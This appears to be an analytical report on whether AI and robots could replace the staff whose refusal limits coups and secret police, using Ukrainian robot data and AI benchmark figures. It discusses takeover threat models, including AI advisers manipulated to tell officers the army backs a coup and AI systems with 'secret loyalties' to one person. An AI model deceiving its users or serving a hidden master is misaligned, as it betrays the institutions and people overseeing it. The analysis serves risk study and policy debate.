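Over half the jobs mixed tasks AI could do with tasks it could not. A case officer, for example, wrote reports but also met informers in borrowed flats. AI could make some of the mixed jobs, such as those of canteen staff and doctors, unnecessary without doing them, because software that replaced other employees would not need meals or medical care.

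AI systems can already do much of the desk work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Freelance projects are usually harder than typing, translating or summarising letters, so the score probably understates what AI could do in a secret police office. The same model scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer but only 51.4% on a test of business workflows, so an office that relied on it would still need people to catch mistakes.

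The change is clearest in reading people's messages. Suppose each of the 10 million residents writes 2,000 words of messages a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 167,000 people, three times the Stasi's staff when scaled to this population. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), the reading would cost roughly $80 million a year. The developer might refuse to serve such a regime, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

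Writing would cost even less. At Fable 5.2's output price, generating the 177,500 Facebook and Instagram posts that the Internet Research Agency aimed at Americans would cost about $700, assuming 100 tokens per post. That is less than one writer's monthly salary. The estimate excludes the images, the accounts and the work of keeping those accounts from being suspended, and the posts might not persuade anyone.

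AI's ability to replace human judgement is harder to assess. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents. Deciding whether a joke at choir practice is a sign of disloyalty is a very open-ended task, and nobody can check the answer afterwards. But a government that does not mind punishing innocent people may not need good judgement.

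AI could replace some informers by reading people's messages. Much of the talk that the Stasi's informers reported would now pass through phones, so a state that can read the messages needs fewer informers. It would still miss what people say only in person.

### Physical work

Robots do much less of the physical work. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026) gives a defence ministry figure of 31,398 for October.

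These robots rarely fight. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one assault brigade, about 95% of robot tasks were logistics or evacuation and only 2% were combat. It concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and do less to make the army deadlier. Soldiers no longer have to carry batteries and water through areas where drones would target them.

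There are exceptions. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on a Russian-held spit of land, where it attacked targets. Small Wars Journal describes one robot, of a type that costs $10,000 to $30,000, that held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, Russian drones beat them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

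People still do much of the work of controlling military robots. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had mapped the route beforehand, and a crew watched for mines and drones. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that crossing a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on board makes the robot more expensive, while computing elsewhere makes it depend on a radio link that can fail.

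Police robots have more modest jobs. Hangzhou, China, put 15 on traffic duty in May 2026, but human officers still do the enforcement (Popa, 2026, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). The robots can spot an e-bike rider without a helmet and issue a polite warning, but Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) notes that they have no guns. Singapore plans to have humanoid robots working alongside its officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). Security robots have been rare in the United States, where journalists found at least 21 deployments in a decade, according to KUAR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

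No robot seems to make arrests. The nearest example is from the battlefield, where more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian unmanned systems in one winter, a Ukrainian minister said in Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Those soldiers presumably expected the machines to kill them if they didn't surrender. The same threat would be a poor way to detain a student in a crowded street, unless the government was willing to kill the student. Machines therefore seem closer to replacing soldiers who shoot than police who make arrests, and a ruler who relied on them might have to use more deadly force than one with ordinary police.

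The gap could close quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version. But a simulation is much more orderly than a real street, and somebody would still have to build the robots. At the Stasi's ratios, the imagined country would need to replace 12,000 guards alone.

### Acquiescence

AI could make some people's acquiescence unnecessary, although it cannot acquiesce on their behalf. Forethought expects that rulers with enough AI workers could ignore strikes. During the strike that defeated the Kapp Putsch, an ordinary laptop could have done the work of the missing typists. Software could also have done more of the banks' work than the power stations', because people would still have had to repair the turbines.

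AI could also change people's expectations, which Singh thinks determine whether undecided officers join a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters make every copy tell them simultaneously that the army supports the coup. This would be more convincing than a radio announcement. Officers could still telephone one another, as they did in Turkey in 2016, and they might distrust software that suddenly recommended treason. The scenario would be much less plausible if different units used advisers from different companies.

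### From replaced staff to a weaker check

Forethought and Hadshar argue that a ruler no longer needs the consent of people whose work AI can do. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone has to persuade such workforces that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need, and Hadshar thinks a small group might then be able to seize a government without help from anyone else. Hadshar also co-wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two sources are not independent.

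The argument is strongest for projects that depend on secrecy. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of being kept, compared with 99% for a secret known to ten. Forethought worries that AI could design and manufacture weapons with so few people involved that nobody could expose the project. It also describes "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually serves one person. Soldiers and officials could not refuse to take part in a takeover if they did not know that the AI systems around them served someone else.

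The number of workers AI could replace can overstate how much it would help keep a project secret. Most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, so very few could have revealed it. Replacing the workers who didn't know would have done little for secrecy.

For takeovers that people can see, the inference is weaker. Suppose that five people hold posts from which one refusal would stop a takeover, and that each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

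1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 67%

Replacing 50,000 clerks who could not have stopped the takeover leaves the chance that someone stops it at 67%. Replacing one of the five people who could stop it with an obedient machine lowers that chance to 59%, and replacing all five lowers it to zero. But if two engineers can switch the machines off, and each has a 20% chance of refusing to go along, the chance rises to 36%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. Still, the example shows that how much of this check AI removes depends far more on which jobs it takes over and who controls the machines than on the number of jobs.

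A job that looks like routine desk work can carry a veto. On the night of South Korea's martial law, the officers controlling the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for 43 minutes. An automated system that followed the defence minister's orders would have cleared the helicopters at once, but one that required a stated purpose might have delayed them even longer. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and no individual to control enough military AI to stage a coup. If governments adopted such rules, and nobody could remove them, automation might even lead to more refusals.

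### Overstaffing, new jobs and maintenance

Large organizations often employed more people than their rulers needed. Per 10 million residents, the Stasi had about 43,500 domestic staff and its Polish counterpart had 6,100. If AI had replaced the additional 37,400, East Germany's rulers would have depended on about as many secret police, relative to population, as Poland's did. Poland had a much stronger opposition, so the extra Stasi staff may have helped keep East Germany's opposition weak, but the comparison makes it unlikely that each of them separately restrained the government.

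However, cheap AI could give every government as much surveillance as East Germany had. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, so AI could let them enforce laws selectively against opponents. On this view, AI would most affect people the police currently have no time to watch. This is a serious danger, but a different one from losing employees who might refuse an order.

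Surveillance technology has also created work, as Xinjiang's hiring of security staff suggests. Suppose that software wrongly flags one resident in a thousand each month. In a country of 10 million, that is 10,000 people. If an officer needs a day to check each one and works 20 days a month, the false alarms alone would occupy 500 officers, half the Gestapo's 1937 staff, scaled to the same population. Today's AI could do some of the checking by reading more of a suspect's messages, which earlier cameras and databases could not do, but it could not visit the suspect's home.

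Machines also need people to maintain them. Mines, drones and broken communications often disable Ukrainian robots. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to rescue one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a bomb-disposal team whose robots failed most often because they lost communications, leaving the team leader to disarm the bomb by hand. According to The Strategist, expanding Ukraine's robot fleet will depend partly on training operators.

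Operators and repair crews could refuse to help with a takeover, but there would be fewer of them than the soldiers they replaced. Most would also work further from the violence, which probably makes refusal less likely. Armies also have reasons to do without operators. American policy keeps a person involved in decisions to kill, but an essay in War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, raises the possibility that human decision-makers might stop systems that act at machine speed from working properly. A commander who removed these people for speed would also remove their chance to refuse, even if unintentionally.

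The companies that supply AI may be a stronger check than the technicians. Anthropic sends some requests about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and according to its product page, customers had no access to Claude Fable 5 for a period. A government whose police relied on AI running on a company's servers would risk losing the service. It could avoid this by seizing the company or running its own copy of a model, and a ruler planning to stay in power illegally would have good reason to do so beforehand.

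### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. A ministry has to buy systems, connect its records, retrain staff and decide who takes the blame for errors. If they are right, AI could be able to do most of the Stasi's desk work years before a country's government came to depend on it, and legislatures and courts would have that time to set rules.

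Regulators and professional associations can slow the adoption of AI in a democracy, but an autocrat can ignore them. War also speeds adoption. Ukraine's robot missions more than quadrupled between January and October 2026, even though its army had good reason to be careful with new equipment. Forethought expects military competition to produce this kind of haste. However, carrying supplies is fairly easy to hand over to robots, so the growth in deliveries is weak evidence of how soon an army would trust them to guard its capital.

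Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a broader objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relationships between people, and deny that even very advanced AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They are probably right that somebody will always have to decide what the system is for and deal with its mistakes. But a secret police force that needed 500 people instead of 55,000 would still be a human bureaucracy, and much easier to staff with loyal supporters.

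### Defenders with AI, and the argument about hacking

Opponents of a takeover could also use AI, for example to find evidence of a plot, organise a strike or check a suspicious broadcast. Forethought agrees that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, but it worries that a few executives or officials could get exclusive access to much better systems. Hadshar mentions several developments that would prevent this, including strong competition between AI companies and AI failing to speed up its own development dramatically.

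Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on how far the AI available to the public lags behind restricted models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public but restricts a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable scored 74.6% on a scientific research test and Mythos scored 75.3%, so the public was barely behind in that field. The public is much further behind in hacking, where Anthropic limits what Fable will do and gives stronger capabilities only to security teams it has approved. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead those models are.

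Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Mythos model because of its hacking ability started a debate about whether fewer people could now threaten a government. The argument that they could is that a handful of people might now be able to carry out attacks that once needed a large skilled team, and could disrupt payments or communications during a political crisis. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, up from 61.7% for the previous version.

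To replace a government, though, hackers who shut down a capital's communications would still need soldiers to obey them and officials to carry out their instructions. The attack would reduce the number of active participants needed, but it would not make anyone else acquiesce, and it might even unite the army against the hackers. This would change if much of the army consisted of machines that hackers could take over. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military systems were neither autonomous nor common enough for that, and robots that mostly deliver supplies have done little to change this.

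Defenders can benefit from the same skills if they get them first. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to companies that run important software and infrastructure, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Forethought had recommended using AI this way to protect governments and AI developers. But under this arrangement one private company decides which organisations get protection early, and a government left off the list would have to wait or ask.
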